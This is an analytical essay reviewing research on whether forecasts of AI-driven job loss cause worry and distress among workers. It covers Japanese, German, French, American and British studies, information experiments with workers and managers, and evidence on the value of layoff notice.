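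Participants rated the statement "I am anxious that my job might be replaced by AI" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). About 47% strongly disagreed, and 17% agreed at least somewhat. The researchers measured distress with the K6, six questions about how often people have felt symptoms of distress in the past 30 days. Scores run from 0 to 24, and about 14% of the sample scored 13 or more, which the researchers treated as severe.

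The researchers had asked about AI only once, so they couldn't cancel out traits such as pessimism by comparing people with themselves. Instead they used an *instrumental variable*, something that shifts people's anxiety about AI but has no other connection to their distress. They chose the International Labour Organization's index of occupational exposure to generative AI. Suppose clerks fear AI more than lorry drivers do because AI can do more of a clerk's work. If clerks are also more distressed, and nothing else about being a clerk affects distress, the extra distress must come from the fear. In its simplest form, the calculation is the same division that Reichert and Tauchmann used in their study of staff cuts:

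effect of anxiety on distress = difference in distress between more and less exposed workers ÷ difference in anxiety between them

After adjustment for age, education, income and other factors, anxiety was about 0.41 of a step higher in the most exposed jobs in the sample than in the least exposed, and distress was about 0.34 of a point higher. Dividing the difference in distress by the difference in anxiety gives 0.82 points of distress for each step of anxiety. The margin of error runs from about −0.4 to 2.0, so the true effect could be zero.

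The researchers preferred a more elaborate model, which sorts distress into low, moderate and severe. It also showed no significant effect in the full sample. When they replaced the ILO's index with a Japanese index of automation risk, which also covers robots, both methods showed a significant harmful effect.

With the ILO's index, the preferred model showed harm among the 4,234 workers aged 35 or under and the 587 self-employed. It showed no significant effect among people aged 36 to 55 or among older workers, though the estimate for older workers pointed towards less distress. Yamada and colleagues suggest that young people have more years of work at stake and self-employed people find it hard to prove their skills to a new employer.

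These explanations are plausible, but the estimates are too large to believe. Suppose a young worker strongly disagrees that she is anxious about AI and has a 5% chance of severe distress. According to the model, coming to "somewhat agree" would raise that chance to about 53%, and coming to "strongly agree" would raise it to about 84%. Nothing in the wider research on job insecurity suggests an effect of that size.

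The preferred model can produce estimates even without a useful instrument, by assuming that all unmeasured factors follow a bell curve. Yamada and colleagues write that they don't rely on this assumption, but some of their results are hard to explain otherwise. When they studied whether self-employed people wanted to quit, exposure had no detectable link to anxiety, yet the model still produced highly significant effects. In the full sample, the simple division put the effect of anxiety on wanting to quit at almost exactly zero, while the preferred model made it large. The finding on self-employed people's distress is also shaky because their exposure only weakly predicted their anxiety. One table gives the self-employed as 22% of the sample and another as 6%, apparently because one of them swaps the self-employed with non-regular workers.

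### Does exposure cause distress only through anxiety?

Even the simple division works only if exposure affects distress through anxiety alone. Distress differs by about a third of a point on a 24-point scale between the most and least exposed jobs, so any other difference between those jobs that changes distress by that much could create the whole effect or hide it.

Yamada and colleagues give three reasons to accept the assumption. The index doesn't depend on workers' state of mind, it measures what AI could do rather than what employers use it for, and they adjusted for education and type of employment. They concede that their data did not let them adjust for broad occupation.

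The second reason is the weakest. Everyone in the sample had used AI, and about two-thirds used it at work. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) shows that exposure also predicts use in Europe, and Hartley and colleagues show the same for the United States. Using AI can change how much work people have and whether they enjoy it. The Keio team adjusted for whether people used a free or paid AI service at work, but not for how much they used it or how it changed their jobs. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, a study of more than 8,000 employees in the EU, links AI systems and automated tracking at work to slightly lower life satisfaction and financial security. Its data did not support the idea that feeling threatened explained the link.

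Exposed jobs also differ from other jobs in ways unrelated to AI. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) compares 754 occupations and finds that the more exposed ones tend to have better working conditions, though the difference shrinks after adjustment for physical demands. Better conditions would lower distress in exposed jobs and hide some of the harm from anxiety about AI. Many exposed workers also spend their days at a computer. In *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), adjusting for workers' use of three other technologies reduced the link between exposure and AI use by a third.

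Young workers in occupations exposed to AI may already have worse job prospects. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) estimates that the number of American workers under 30 in exposed occupations fell by about 8% over three years for each standard-deviation increase in exposure. If something similar is happening in Japan, young people there may be distressed because they can't find a way out of a bad job, whether or not they fear losing it to AI.

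The margins of error are probably too narrow as well. The researchers assigned exposure scores to 180 combinations of industry and occupation, so the 9,117 participants share at most 180 different scores. The calculation allowed for similarities among people in the same prefecture, but not among people in the same kind of job. The study is a reason to watch young workers who are anxious about AI, but it doesn't establish that the anxiety made them ill.

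### Robots, routine work and earlier AI

Older studies of automation cover more years and use better measures of health, but their results conflict. Abeliansky, Beulmann and Prettner (2024), in *Are they coming for us?*, combined German workers' mental health scores from 2002 to 2018 with the number of robots in 14 manufacturing sectors. Mental health got worse as the number of robots rose, most of all among workers near retirement and those in low-skilled or routine jobs.

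The researchers traced the harm mainly to worry about job security and a weaker sense of achievement at work. Prettner told WU Vienna's *Humans vs. machines?* (2024) that a general dislike of technology was not the cause. Yamada and colleagues cite this study in support of their own, but the finding about achievement counts against their assumption that exposure to automation harms people only through fear.

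Blasco, Rochut and Rouland (2024), in *Displaced or depressed?*, studied 13,544 French employees in 2016. They called a job automatable if it was repetitive, easy to monitor and governed by detailed instructions, and 19% of the sample had such jobs. These workers were 7.8 percentage points more likely than the others to have major depression or an anxiety disorder. When the researchers compared them with people in other jobs who were similar in past health, income, occupation and many other working conditions, the gap fell to 3.2 points, still about a fifth of the overall rate among workers in automatable jobs.

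Repetitive work under close supervision may depress people even if it is never automated. Workers in these jobs reported more job insecurity, which fits the idea that fear played a part, but they also reported more intense work. Blasco and colleagues found similar results using other measures of automation risk, but caution that workers may have chosen their employers for reasons that also affect health.

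Other researchers have found no harm among German workers. Blasco and colleagues describe a study by Gihleb and others that linked robots to more mental health problems in the United States but not in Germany, where Abeliansky and colleagues found harm. *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (Giuntella, Konig and Stella, 2025) followed German workers from 2000 to 2020, compared occupations by their exposure to AI, and found no sizeable damage to well-being or mental health. If anything, exposed workers' health improved, perhaps because their jobs became less physically demanding.

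Giuntella and colleagues' data end two years before the release of ChatGPT, at a time when few office workers had reason to think AI would replace them. Their study is therefore good evidence that early AI did little harm to the people who worked with it, but only weak evidence about the fear workers feel now. The age group that suffers most also differs between studies. It was workers near retirement in Germany, those in middle age in France, and the young in Japan. Differences between robots, routine jobs and generative AI could explain this, but at least some of the age patterns may be due to chance.

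### A proposed diagnosis

In *Artificial Intelligence Replacement Dysfunction (AIRD)* (September 2025), McNamara and Thornton proposed that term for the distress of people who face "the threat or reality" of losing their job to AI. They describe an intense and lasting fear of job loss or becoming obsolete, often severe enough to interfere with daily life. Sufferers may be anxious, sleepless, hopeless or paranoid, and may lose their sense of who they are without their occupation. Some may deny that AI matters. McNamara and Thornton recommend established treatments, such as cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, along with help in finding a sense of worth outside work.

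They reached this description without studying any patients or presenting survey data, and they predict how people will react more than they report how people have reacted. They call AIRD a "proposed clinical construct" and note that it is not in the DSM, the manual that American psychiatrists use for diagnosis. To establish a new disorder, researchers would have to show that its symptoms occur together, that different clinicians recognise it in the same patients, and that it differs from conditions such as depression or adjustment disorder, which already covers excessive distress after a stressful event. They also put people who fear losing their job in the same category as people who have lost it, although the two groups differ in health.

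McNamara and Thornton include a screening questionnaire with five statements, each scored from 0 to 4, and suggest that a total of 10 or more may call for further exploration. No one has validated the questionnaire or the cut-off. The support worker could score 4 for worrying that AI will replace her, 4 for feeling that her skills are becoming obsolete and 2 for having trouble imagining a meaningful future in her career. She would reach 10 even if she scored 0 for emotional distress and slept well. Someone who realistically expects their occupation to disappear could easily get the same score.

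Accounts of AIRD have become less qualified as the idea has spread. The University of Florida's *UF researchers identify mental health effects of AI-driven job insecurity* (2026) describes AIRD as a proposal, but its headline suggests a discovery. Hartley and colleagues, who are economists, wrote that psychiatrists had "identified a syndrome". Landymore, in *It Turns Out That Constantly Telling Workers They’re About to Be Replaced*, acknowledges that AIRD is not a recognised diagnosis, but the headline blames the distress on constantly telling workers they will be replaced. McNamara and Thornton did not test that claim. The distress they describe may well be real, and a doctor can treat a patient's insomnia and fear without a new diagnosis.

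### Where the fear comes from

None of these researchers recorded which forecasts workers had read. Workers can also learn to fear AI from using it, from their employer or from layoffs nearby, and Hartley and colleagues make a good case that using it is one source. In their survey, people who use AI at work put their chance of losing their job to it within two years at 25%, compared with 18% among those who don't. Among users, an extra ten hours of use a week was associated with a perceived risk 3.2 percentage points higher, even within the same broad occupation. The more fearful users were more likely to use AI for programming, mathematics and technology design, while the less fearful were more likely to use it for writing. Yet vacancies and layoffs in occupations exposed to AI had not changed significantly.

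Hartley and colleagues conclude that people learn what AI can do by watching it do their work. A support worker who sees a chatbot settle a complaint in seconds, when it would have taken her twenty minutes, can work out what that might mean without hearing it from Amodei. But people who use AI heavily may also read more about it, and this survey can't separate the effect of using AI from the effect of reading about it. Using AI at work also can't explain the 18% average among people who don't use it there.

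Employers also give workers reasons to worry. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports a Gallup survey of 23,717 employees in February 2026, in which 18% thought they were likely to lose their job to AI or automation within five years. The figure was 23% among employees whose employer had adopted AI. These employees were also more likely than others to say that their employer was cutting staff (23% compared with 16%).

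The timing of the fear doesn't show whether forecasts caused it either. The share of workers who thought they were very likely to lose their jobs was about 3 to 4% in most of Gallup's waves, both before and after Amodei's warning in May 2025, which suggests the warning didn't convince many of them. Milder fear did grow, with Saad's figure rising seven points in a year, but over the same period AI improved, more employers adopted it and more companies blamed it for layoffs. To isolate the effect of a forecast, researchers have to show it to some randomly chosen people and not to others.

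## What a forecast does to the people who read it

In an *information experiment*, researchers give randomly chosen people a piece of information and compare their answers with those of people who did not get it. Suppose 1,000 call-centre workers take an online survey. The software picks 500 at random to read a forecast that AI will do their work by 2030, and the other 500 go straight to the questions. Pessimists, heavy users of AI and people with harsh managers end up in both groups in about equal numbers, so these differences can't explain why one group worries more than the other. The calculation is a subtraction:

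effect of the forecast = average worry of those who read it − average worry of those who did not

Two groups in an experiment will usually differ slightly by chance, even if the forecast has no effect. With *n* people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 2 × √(2/n) standard deviations, or 0.13 for groups of 500. Messages about automation have mostly changed workers' worry by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, so an experiment with 500 people per group can easily miss a real effect.

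### Does a sooner date frighten people more?

Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, tested this on 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected AI to become able to replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The predicted date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A fourth group read no timeline.

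Forecasts with earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned about losing their jobs. They also did not raise support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or public money for retraining. Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a timeline and compared them with the fourth group, which had not. The people who had read a timeline were modestly more concerned about technological unemployment, but they wanted the same policies.

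UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that when the texts were taken separately, only the 2060 one raised worry significantly. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found the distant date more credible, though they did not test how credible people found the forecasts. Their explanation makes sense for early 2024, when someone who had watched ChatGPT invent a legal case might well have doubted that it would replace legal clerks within two years.

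Chance could also explain the result. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people, and the margin of error on a comparison between two of them was about 0.11 standard deviations. The 2026 and 2060 texts could have had nearly the same effect, with one just reaching significance and the other just missing it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that distant dates frighten people more than near ones. The date could still matter, because a comparison between groups of this size would miss an effect of 0.1 standard deviations more often than it would detect one.

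The experiment is now more than two and a half years old. The year 2026 is nearly over and American unemployment is about 4%, so readers who ignored the earliest date were right to expect to keep their jobs. But AI has improved a great deal, and the survey by Hartley and colleagues showed that many people now fear for their jobs without any prompting. The Boston Fed's *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* found that fear of losing a job to AI spread during 2025 across education levels, industries and age groups.

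A forecast for 2028 might therefore frighten people more than a forecast for 2026 did in 2024, because they now find such forecasts believable. It might also frighten them less, because they have heard similar forecasts before. The public still doubts the fastest forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked in spring 2026 when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests), 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. All three groups gave similar forecasts for the end of 2026, so the public's doubts are about how fast AI will improve after that. Until someone repeats Menon and Zhang's experiment, their result is a weak guide to how people would react to a short timeline today.

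### News about a worker's own occupation

A support worker who reads a forecast about jobs in general can assume that it applies to someone else. In *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023) made that harder by giving some workers a figure for their own occupation. They surveyed 3,012 employed people in Germany in May and June 2022 and asked each for their exact occupation, from a list of more than 4,000. A random group then read one sentence, with a chart, giving the percentage of their occupation's core tasks that are "as of today automatable".

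The percentages came from a tool run by the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. The institute's experts list the core tasks of each occupation and judge which of them a computer or computer-controlled machine could do entirely by itself. The percentages measure exposure to all digital technology, not just AI. Office administrators score 100% and social workers 0%.

Most people had underestimated their exposure. In occupations where machines could do at least half of the tasks, the median guess was 30%, but the true median was 75%. In less exposed occupations, the median guess was 20% and the true median was 25%. The guesses differed much less between the two groups than the true figures did, so workers seem to have had little idea how exposed their occupation was compared with others.

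The sentence raised readers' concern about their working future by 0.10 standard deviations on average and by 0.16 in the more exposed occupations. Most of the increase came from fears that new technology would take over many of their tasks and that their job would no longer exist in a few years. Concern barely changed in the less exposed occupations.

People in the more exposed occupations also became more willing to train. Without the information, they put their chance of taking a substantial course for their current job within two years at 37.6% on average, and their chance of retraining for a different occupation at 25.6%. The information raised the first figure by 4.6 percentage points and the second by 5.2. It also made them willing to give up another 2.6% of their wages while training. Hardly anything changed for people in less exposed occupations, but the difference between the two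 groups was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for running many tests.

These are only plans, and people often don't take the courses they plan to take. At the end of the survey, Lergetporer and colleagues gave everyone a chance to act immediately by offering more information about courses and how to pay for them. About 39% accepted, and participants who had been told how exposed their occupation was accepted no more often than the rest. Among those who planned to retrain, the participants told about their exposure also chose new occupations that were, on average, no less exposed than the ones the others chose. A worker who learns only that her own occupation is exposed still doesn't know which others are safer.

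### Bad news without retraining

In an American experiment, bad news about automation did not increase plans to retrain. For *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (2023), Golin and Rauh surveyed 4,284 people aged 24 to 54 in March and April 2022. They asked participants how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, within ten years because of automation, robots and AI. The average answer was 35%. Half then saw a figure for their own occupation, in red if it was higher than their guess and in green if it was lower.

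The figure was only the average guess of people in the same occupation in an earlier survey, in May 2020. Golin and Rauh used it to push people's beliefs up or down and did not defend it as a forecast. They told some participants that it came from expert economists at the University of Oxford and others that it came from people in jobs like theirs. The stated source made little difference, although attributing the figure to fellow workers had slightly more effect on support for redistribution.

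People whose figure was 50 to 100 points higher than their own guess wanted an average income tax rate four points higher and a universal basic income more than twice as large. Few participants can have had news that bad, and smaller surprises had smaller effects. Bad news also made people more likely to say they would join a union and less likely to say they would vote. Good news changed attitudes much less.

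Golin and Rauh changed some participants' fear of automation by showing them a figure, but this had no significant effect on those participants' plans to retrain or switch occupation. Among participants who saw no figure, those who feared automation most were also the most likely to plan both. An ordinary survey would have shown only this correlation and suggested that frightening workers gets them to retrain.

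### Why the German workers planned to train and the Americans did not

One possible reason is that the Germans learned how many of their tasks a machine could do, which implies that the job will change, while the Americans saw a probability of losing the job altogether. People who expect their work to change can see a use for a training course, but those who expect it to disappear may see more use in a union or a basic income.

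The answers of the Germans who got no information give some support for this. The more exposed they believed their occupation to be, the more likely they were to plan further training for it, but only up to an exposure of about 50%. Beyond that, they were less likely to plan it, and only their interest in switching to another occupation kept rising. A forecast that a whole occupation will disappear might therefore discourage people from improving the skills they have.

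The participants' earlier beliefs could also help explain the difference. Most of the Germans had guessed too low, so on average the information was bad news. The American figures came from other workers' guesses, so they were good news for many participants, and the effects of good and bad news would partly cancel out in an average. But Golin and Rauh looked separately at people who got bad news and still found no effect on retraining, so earlier beliefs can't be the whole explanation.

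Training may also be easier to get in Germany. A 2020 law lets the Federal Employment Agency pay up to the full cost of courses longer than 120 hours, depending on the size of the company. The law is aimed at people whose work could be replaced by technology. Even so, 45% of the Germans said they couldn't afford training, about as many said their employer didn't support it, and 35% said they had no time. If lack of money stopped the Americans, it should have stopped many of the Germans too.

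In their survey for *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2023) found that fear of losing one's own job to automation was more strongly linked to willingness to train in the United States than in Germany. They suggest that Americans have to look after themselves because their safety net is weaker. The result counts against the idea that Americans are less inclined to train when they feel threatened, but it is only a correlation, of the kind that Golin and Rauh's experiment failed to confirm.

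Nobody has tested the German message in the United States or the American one in Germany, so researchers can't yet say which of these explanations is right. The explanation based on the kind of news is the easiest to test, because a single survey could give half its participants the share of tasks affected and the other half a probability of job loss.

### Calming messages and frightening stories

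Arntz and colleagues also tested whether research findings could calm people. In February and March 2019 they surveyed 5,147 people in the two countries, all working or looking for work. More than half expected digital technology to raise unemployment, and about a tenth expected it to lower it. A randomly chosen group then read that new technology does not necessarily reduce employment, because it can make firms more competitive and lead them to hire. As evidence, they read about a study of 17 advanced economies in which hours worked had stayed the same although firms used more robots.

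This text lowered concern about rising unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations. Another text explained that technology shifts work from less educated to more educated people. It had little effect, probably because around 90% of participants already expected technology to affect some groups more than others.

The calming text affected people differently depending on their views of technology. Technological pessimists became less worried about unemployment in general, while worry about one's own job changed mainly among less pessimistic people. Optimists wanted less government help for workers after reading it, people with neutral views wanted somewhat more, and pessimists did not change their minds about policy. An average across the three groups would hide most of these differences. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* reports a similar division in opinion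 about AI. In that survey, 37.5% of people thought AI replaces workers and does broad economic harm, 33.5% thought it complements workers' skills, and the rest were sceptical or unsure. The first group wanted to tax and regulate AI, while the second preferred to help workers adapt.

General news also seems not to change how people see their own prospects. Golin and Rauh describe an experiment by Ladreit (2022) in which information about the whole economy changed how much automation people expected overall, but not in their own occupation. This could be why Menon and Zhang's texts, which listed many professions, had only a modest effect.

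In a randomised experiment with 314 people, reported in the 2026 preprint *Understanding AI Anxiety in the Workplace*, those who read stories in which AI takes control away from humans became more anxious that AI would replace them at work. The increase depended on how useful they considered AI, but not on how easy they found it to use. The result suggests that a forecaster can raise fear about jobs without giving any figures about jobs, which matters because leaders of AI companies often discuss unemployment and loss of control in the same interview. With 314 people in two groups, the margin of error would be about 0.23 standard deviations either way, so the experiment can't measure the effect precisely. A second study, of 1,189 people, found the same link but was not randomised.

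Hands-on experience had a different effect. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) studied 1,041 British adults and randomly assigned some of them to use generative AI. Those who used it felt no more at risk afterwards and liked the technology better, though they also moved left politically and became more supportive of progressive social policy. This seems to conflict with Hartley and colleagues' finding that the heaviest users of AI are the most afraid. A short trial with the tools of 2023 may not affect people the way using today's tools at work all week does, or fearful people may use AI more to keep up.

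### Managers and employers

Forecasts also reach the people who decide whether to buy AI and whom to hire. For *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain in November 2025. Each watched one of three videos, about two minutes long, that summarised evidence that AI displaces workers, summarised evidence that it makes them more productive, or gave neutral facts about AI companies.

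The displacement video lowered managers' intention to adopt AI or argue for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, around three times the effect that any of the messages had on workers' worry. About two-thirds of the managers who watched it scored below the average of the neutral group. The managers had been optimistic, and only 13% had expected AI mainly to displace labour, so many of them did not already believe the video's message. The productivity video had no effect on average, presumably because the managers already believed its message.

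As well as reducing managers' interest in AI, the displacement video lowered their intentions to hire and keep staff by 0.2 standard deviations. Both effects were larger among those who had been planning to hire. Merritt and colleagues think that managers became cautious and preferred to leave things as they were. If managers acted on these intentions, firms would adopt AI more slowly, which would delay some of the job losses the forecast predicts. They would also hire fewer people, which would bring other losses forward. For example, the support worker might keep her job for longer, but a graduate hoping to join her team might find no vacancy.

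German tax advisers reacted differently. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, sent a survey to all licensed tax advisers in Germany, many of whom employ staff, between November 2024 and April 2025. Random groups saw figures from the official tool that Lergetporer and colleagues had used, for example that computers could do 100% of a tax clerk's core tasks and 62% of a tax adviser's. The employers had guessed lower and raised their estimates, mostly for their clerks and assistants. They then reported more plans to train staff and adopt AI, and expected higher profits but hardly any wage growth.

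The employers did not change their plans to hire or dismiss people. Brüll and colleagues also matched the employers' answers to Germany's largest collection of job advertisements and found no change in the vacancies these employers posted. The advertisement data are some of the best evidence in the field because they record what employers did.

The content of the messages probably explains much of the contrast with the managers Merritt and colleagues studied. An employer can infer from a percentage of automatable tasks that the firm could get more work out of its staff, whereas a video about lost jobs draws attention to the people who would suffer. The tax advisers' position may matter too. German law largely fixes their fees and clerks have been scarce for years, so advisers can profit from automation by serving more clients with the clerks they have. Middle managers see little of the profit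 from AI and have to deal with their teams.

### Trust in democracy

*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) begins with survey answers from 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI destroys more jobs than it creates were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after the researchers adjusted for politics, background and general attitudes to technology.

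The survey dates from 2021, before ChatGPT. Europeans leaned only slightly towards the gloomy view. Their average answer was 3.16 on a five-point scale, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*, which calls this "well above the neutral midpoint" although the difference is 0.16 of a point. The survey also can't show whether the gloomy view leads to distrust of government or the other way round, since people who distrust their government may expect it to let AI destroy jobs.

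Granulo and colleagues ran two experiments, with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. Participants read about a future in which AI either replaces more jobs than it creates or creates more than it replaces. Those who read about net job losses reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and less willingness to take part in political decisions about AI. ScienceBlog describes the effect as very large.

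The experiment compared people who read bad news with people who read good news, and had no group that read neither. The difference in trust could have come from the gloomy text lowering it, the cheerful text raising it, or both. A forecaster deciding whether to publish a warning needs to know how it compares with saying nothing, which this experiment didn't test. Participants may also have been describing how much trust would remain in the future they had just imagined, rather than how much they had lost.

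Golin and Rauh similarly found that bad news made people less inclined to vote, so the worry is reasonable. In LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), Granulo suggests telling people that the future of AI is not fixed and that democratic choices can shape it. That may be good advice, but the two experiments compared predictions about jobs and did not test such a message.

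### From minutes to months

All these experiments measured attitudes, beliefs or plans, usually within minutes of a single message. None measured depression, sleep or medical treatment. The Gallup and Keio studies came closer to measuring illness, but they did not record which forecasts workers had read. *Artificial Intelligence Perceptions and Life Satisfaction* (Hinks, 2024) found that Europeans with negative views of AI are less satisfied with their lives, but people who are unhappy for other reasons may also view AI more negatively.

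A jump in worry that fades by the evening does little harm. In the German panel, the lasting damage to mental health grew with each year of worry, so the harm a forecast does depends heavily on whether it still bothers people months later. The only evidence on this from an automation experiment comes from Arntz and colleagues, who questioned 2,225 of their American participants again after four weeks. The beliefs of those who had read the study's messages had not reverted. But a belief corrected by research may last longer than a fright, and four weeks is short compared with the span of a five-year forecast.

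People in the comparison groups had already seen plenty of news about automation, so the experiments measure the effect of one more message. Outside the survey, people see many such headlines, and the repetition could wear them down or make them stop listening. Survey participants also read attentively because they are paid to, while the support worker may glance at a headline on the bus and forget it.

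Several newer experiments will help show how forecasts affect the people who read them. *AI Survey France* (Aghion, 2026) is a registered study of about 5,000 people, half of whom see a chart of how AI affects their occupation. It measures anxiety about future employment and satisfaction with work, but only in the same survey that shows the chart. *AI versus Human Sources of Earnings Risk and Perceived Economic Well-Being* (2026) tests whether a 50% chance of losing some paid tasks feels worse when AI is the cause, but participants only imagine the risk. *Worker Perceptions of Employment Risk* is closer to what forecasters need, because it gives people information about employment risk, questions them again two weeks later and then follows their jobs and wages in linked records. The same design with health records would answer much of the question.

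Such a study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, researchers need about 16 ÷ d² people in each group. Suppose regular forecasts made five more workers in every 100 worry, and that worry lowers mental health by 0.125 standard deviations, as it did in the German panel. The average effect would be 0.05 × 0.125, or about 0.006 standard deviations, and each group would need roughly 400,000 people. If the forecasts instead made 40 more in every 100 worry, the average effect would be 0.05 standard deviations and each group would need 6,400 people.

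That suggests two studies. A public employment service could run the larger one. If it already planned to write to workers about their occupations' exposure to AI, it could send the letters in random order over two years and compare prescriptions, sick leave, course enrolments and job changes between workers who had received the letter and those still waiting for it. Everyone would eventually get the information, and the results would come from official registers rather than questionnaires.

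The smaller study would need a much bigger difference in what people read. Researchers could recruit about 13,000 workers in exposed occupations and record their mental health and sleep. For the next year, they could pay half of them to use a filter that hides stories about AI and jobs, and let the others read as usual. This would be easier to justify than deliberately frightening half of them for a year. The researchers would log which forecasts appeared on each person's screen and measure health every three months. Hiding the news could leave someone unprepared for a real dismissal, so everyone would still get any notice about their own employer.

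Both studies should continue past the forecast dates. Researchers can't tell before then whether people who keep their jobs stop worrying, or whether those who trained, saved or changed occupation are better off for it.

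## What an early warning is worth, and what a false alarm costs

A warning can make up for the worry it causes if people use it to escape the worst of the loss. Researchers can measure both the worry and the benefit in British redundancies, because some workers see the dismissal coming and some find another job before it happens. Miele studied 1,479 workers who lost their jobs through redundancy up to 2019, using a British survey that interviews about 40,000 people every year. In British law, redundancy means that the employer has closed, has shut a section or no longer needs a kind of work, so a worker's poor health should rarely be the cause.

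Every second year, the survey asked people how likely they were to lose their job in the next 12 months. Among those who went on to lose it, the share who answered "likely" or "very likely" rose from 20% to 43% in the year before the redundancy. Miele compared the change in their mental health over that year with the change among people who stayed in work, weighting the second group to match the first in age, education, industry and other characteristics:

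effect of expecting redundancy = change among workers about to lose their jobs − change among workers who kept theirs

Severe mental distress rose by 11 percentage points among workers who expected their redundancy. About 12% of the redundant workers had been severely distressed the year before, so a rise of that size would nearly double the rate. Workers who did not expect their redundancy were no more distressed than before. The average rise among everyone who faced redundancy was 3 points.

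To estimate what workers gain by leaving early, Miele compared 574 who moved to another job without a spell of unemployment with 607 who became unemployed. At the first interview after the redundancy, moving in time meant 22 more hours of work a week and £1,428 more a month before tax, or 75% of the hours and 70% of the income that the unemployed group had lost. It also lowered severe distress by 7 points (8 in one part of the paper), at least as much as losing the job had raised it. Three years later, the difference in income had shrunk to about £400 a month.

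Only the workers who moved got these gains. Those who expected the redundancy were 10 percentage points more likely to avoid unemployment than those who didn't. Even if the expectation caused that whole difference, for every 100 workers who expected the redundancy, 10 avoided unemployment because they expected it and 11 became severely distressed. The distress did not seem to stop people from looking for work, since it was as common among those who moved in time as among those who didn't.

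People who find a new job quickly may also differ from those who don't. Miele adjusted for many personal characteristics and for how many vacancies each worker's industry had, but a survey can't record everything that helps, such as a friend at another firm. Vacancies mattered a great deal, because workers were less likely to get out in time when their industry was hiring little. Britain's job market was also strong in those years, with employment rising from 70.5% of working-age people in 2010 to 76.2% in 2019. If the support worker's insurer replaces her with software, other insurers will probably be buying it too, so she could suffer the distress of expecting dismissal and still have nowhere to move.

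### Redundancies in Australia

Bargain, Hérault and Nettle (2026), in *Job Loss and Mental Health*, followed 14,195 Australians from 2001 to 2022 and got a different result. Mental health declined before a job loss whether or not people expected it. In the three months before the loss, it was 2.1 points lower on a scale from 0 to 100 among people who had seen no chance of losing their job, and 1.2 points lower among those who had seen some chance. Bargain and colleagues suspect the cause was worsening conditions at work, such as frozen wages, shorter hours or conflict. If the same was true in Britain, some of Miele's 11 points came from working for a failing firm and would have occurred even if workers had not been warned.

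The Australian survey doesn't separate redundancy from being fired, so some people may have lost their jobs because their mental health was already declining. The researchers also counted someone who saw a 1% chance of dismissal as expecting it, which is odd, but they got similar results, with wider margins of error, with a 50% threshold.

People who had expected to lose their job recovered no faster afterwards. People who found a new job returned to their usual mental health within about nine months, while those still unemployed after a year remained about three points below theirs. On this evidence, a warning protects people's mental health only if it helps them into another job. There may also be less immediate harm to prevent than one might think. In *The short-run effects of unexpected job loss on health*, Been, Suari-Andreu and Knoef (2025) found no immediate decline in health among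 Dutch workers who lost their jobs unexpectedly. These workers also had fewer headaches and less fatigue.

### Longer notice in Sweden

All OECD countries require employers to tell workers about a layoff in advance. Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of a longer warning in *Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency*, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025.

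Many Swedish agreements for private-sector office workers give people over 55 six extra months of notice if they have at least ten years' service. People who get notice just before and just after turning 55 are otherwise much alike, so a jump in outcomes at that age is probably due to the rule. Workers just under 55 got 6.7 months of notice on average, and those just over 55 got 2.6 months more. Over the next two years, the older group spent about 1.2 months less out of work. Their pay in the next job was 6.1% lower than in the old one, compared with 9.3% lower for the younger group, but the younger group caught up within two years.

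Some employers paid severance instead of giving the longer notice, so the researchers had to separate the effect of the warning from that of the money. They used the fact that workers under 55 got more severance when many of the colleagues leaving with them were over 55. An extra month of notice cut the time out of work by 0.6 months and raised the next wage by 1.7%. An extra month's pay in severance lengthened the time out of work by 1.5 months and had no effect on the next wage.

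The warning worked because people could look for a job while they still had one. The share of employees actively looking for another job rose from about 10% to about 30% once they got notice. Employed people were also 12 to 29% more likely to find a job than unemployed people who searched the same amount.

Employers paid for some of this. A worker under notice produced roughly a third less, and firms kept some people in jobs that it would have been more efficient to end sooner. In months of pay for each worker with longer notice, leaving out severance because it only moves money from the firm to the worker, the sum is:

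1.16 (worker's gain) − 0.49 (lower output) − 0.38 (delayed layoffs) ≈ 0.29

The margin of error is about 0.7 either way, so the net gain to the economy could be zero or slightly negative. The gain to the workers is much more certain. But they were all office workers in their fifties who already had months of notice, and the study did not measure their health.

### Why a forecast is worth less than a notice

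A layoff notice goes to a particular worker, who can be fairly sure that the job will end, although employers occasionally cancel layoffs. But even if Amodei was right that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs, no reader could tell from his forecast whether theirs would be one of them.

In Sweden, the employer first reports that it intends to dismiss a certain number of people, and individuals learn only later that they are among them. Some employees began looking for work after the general report, but the number rose sharply after the personal notice, and contact with the public employment service increased only then. A forecast for a whole country is far vaguer than a report about one's own firm.

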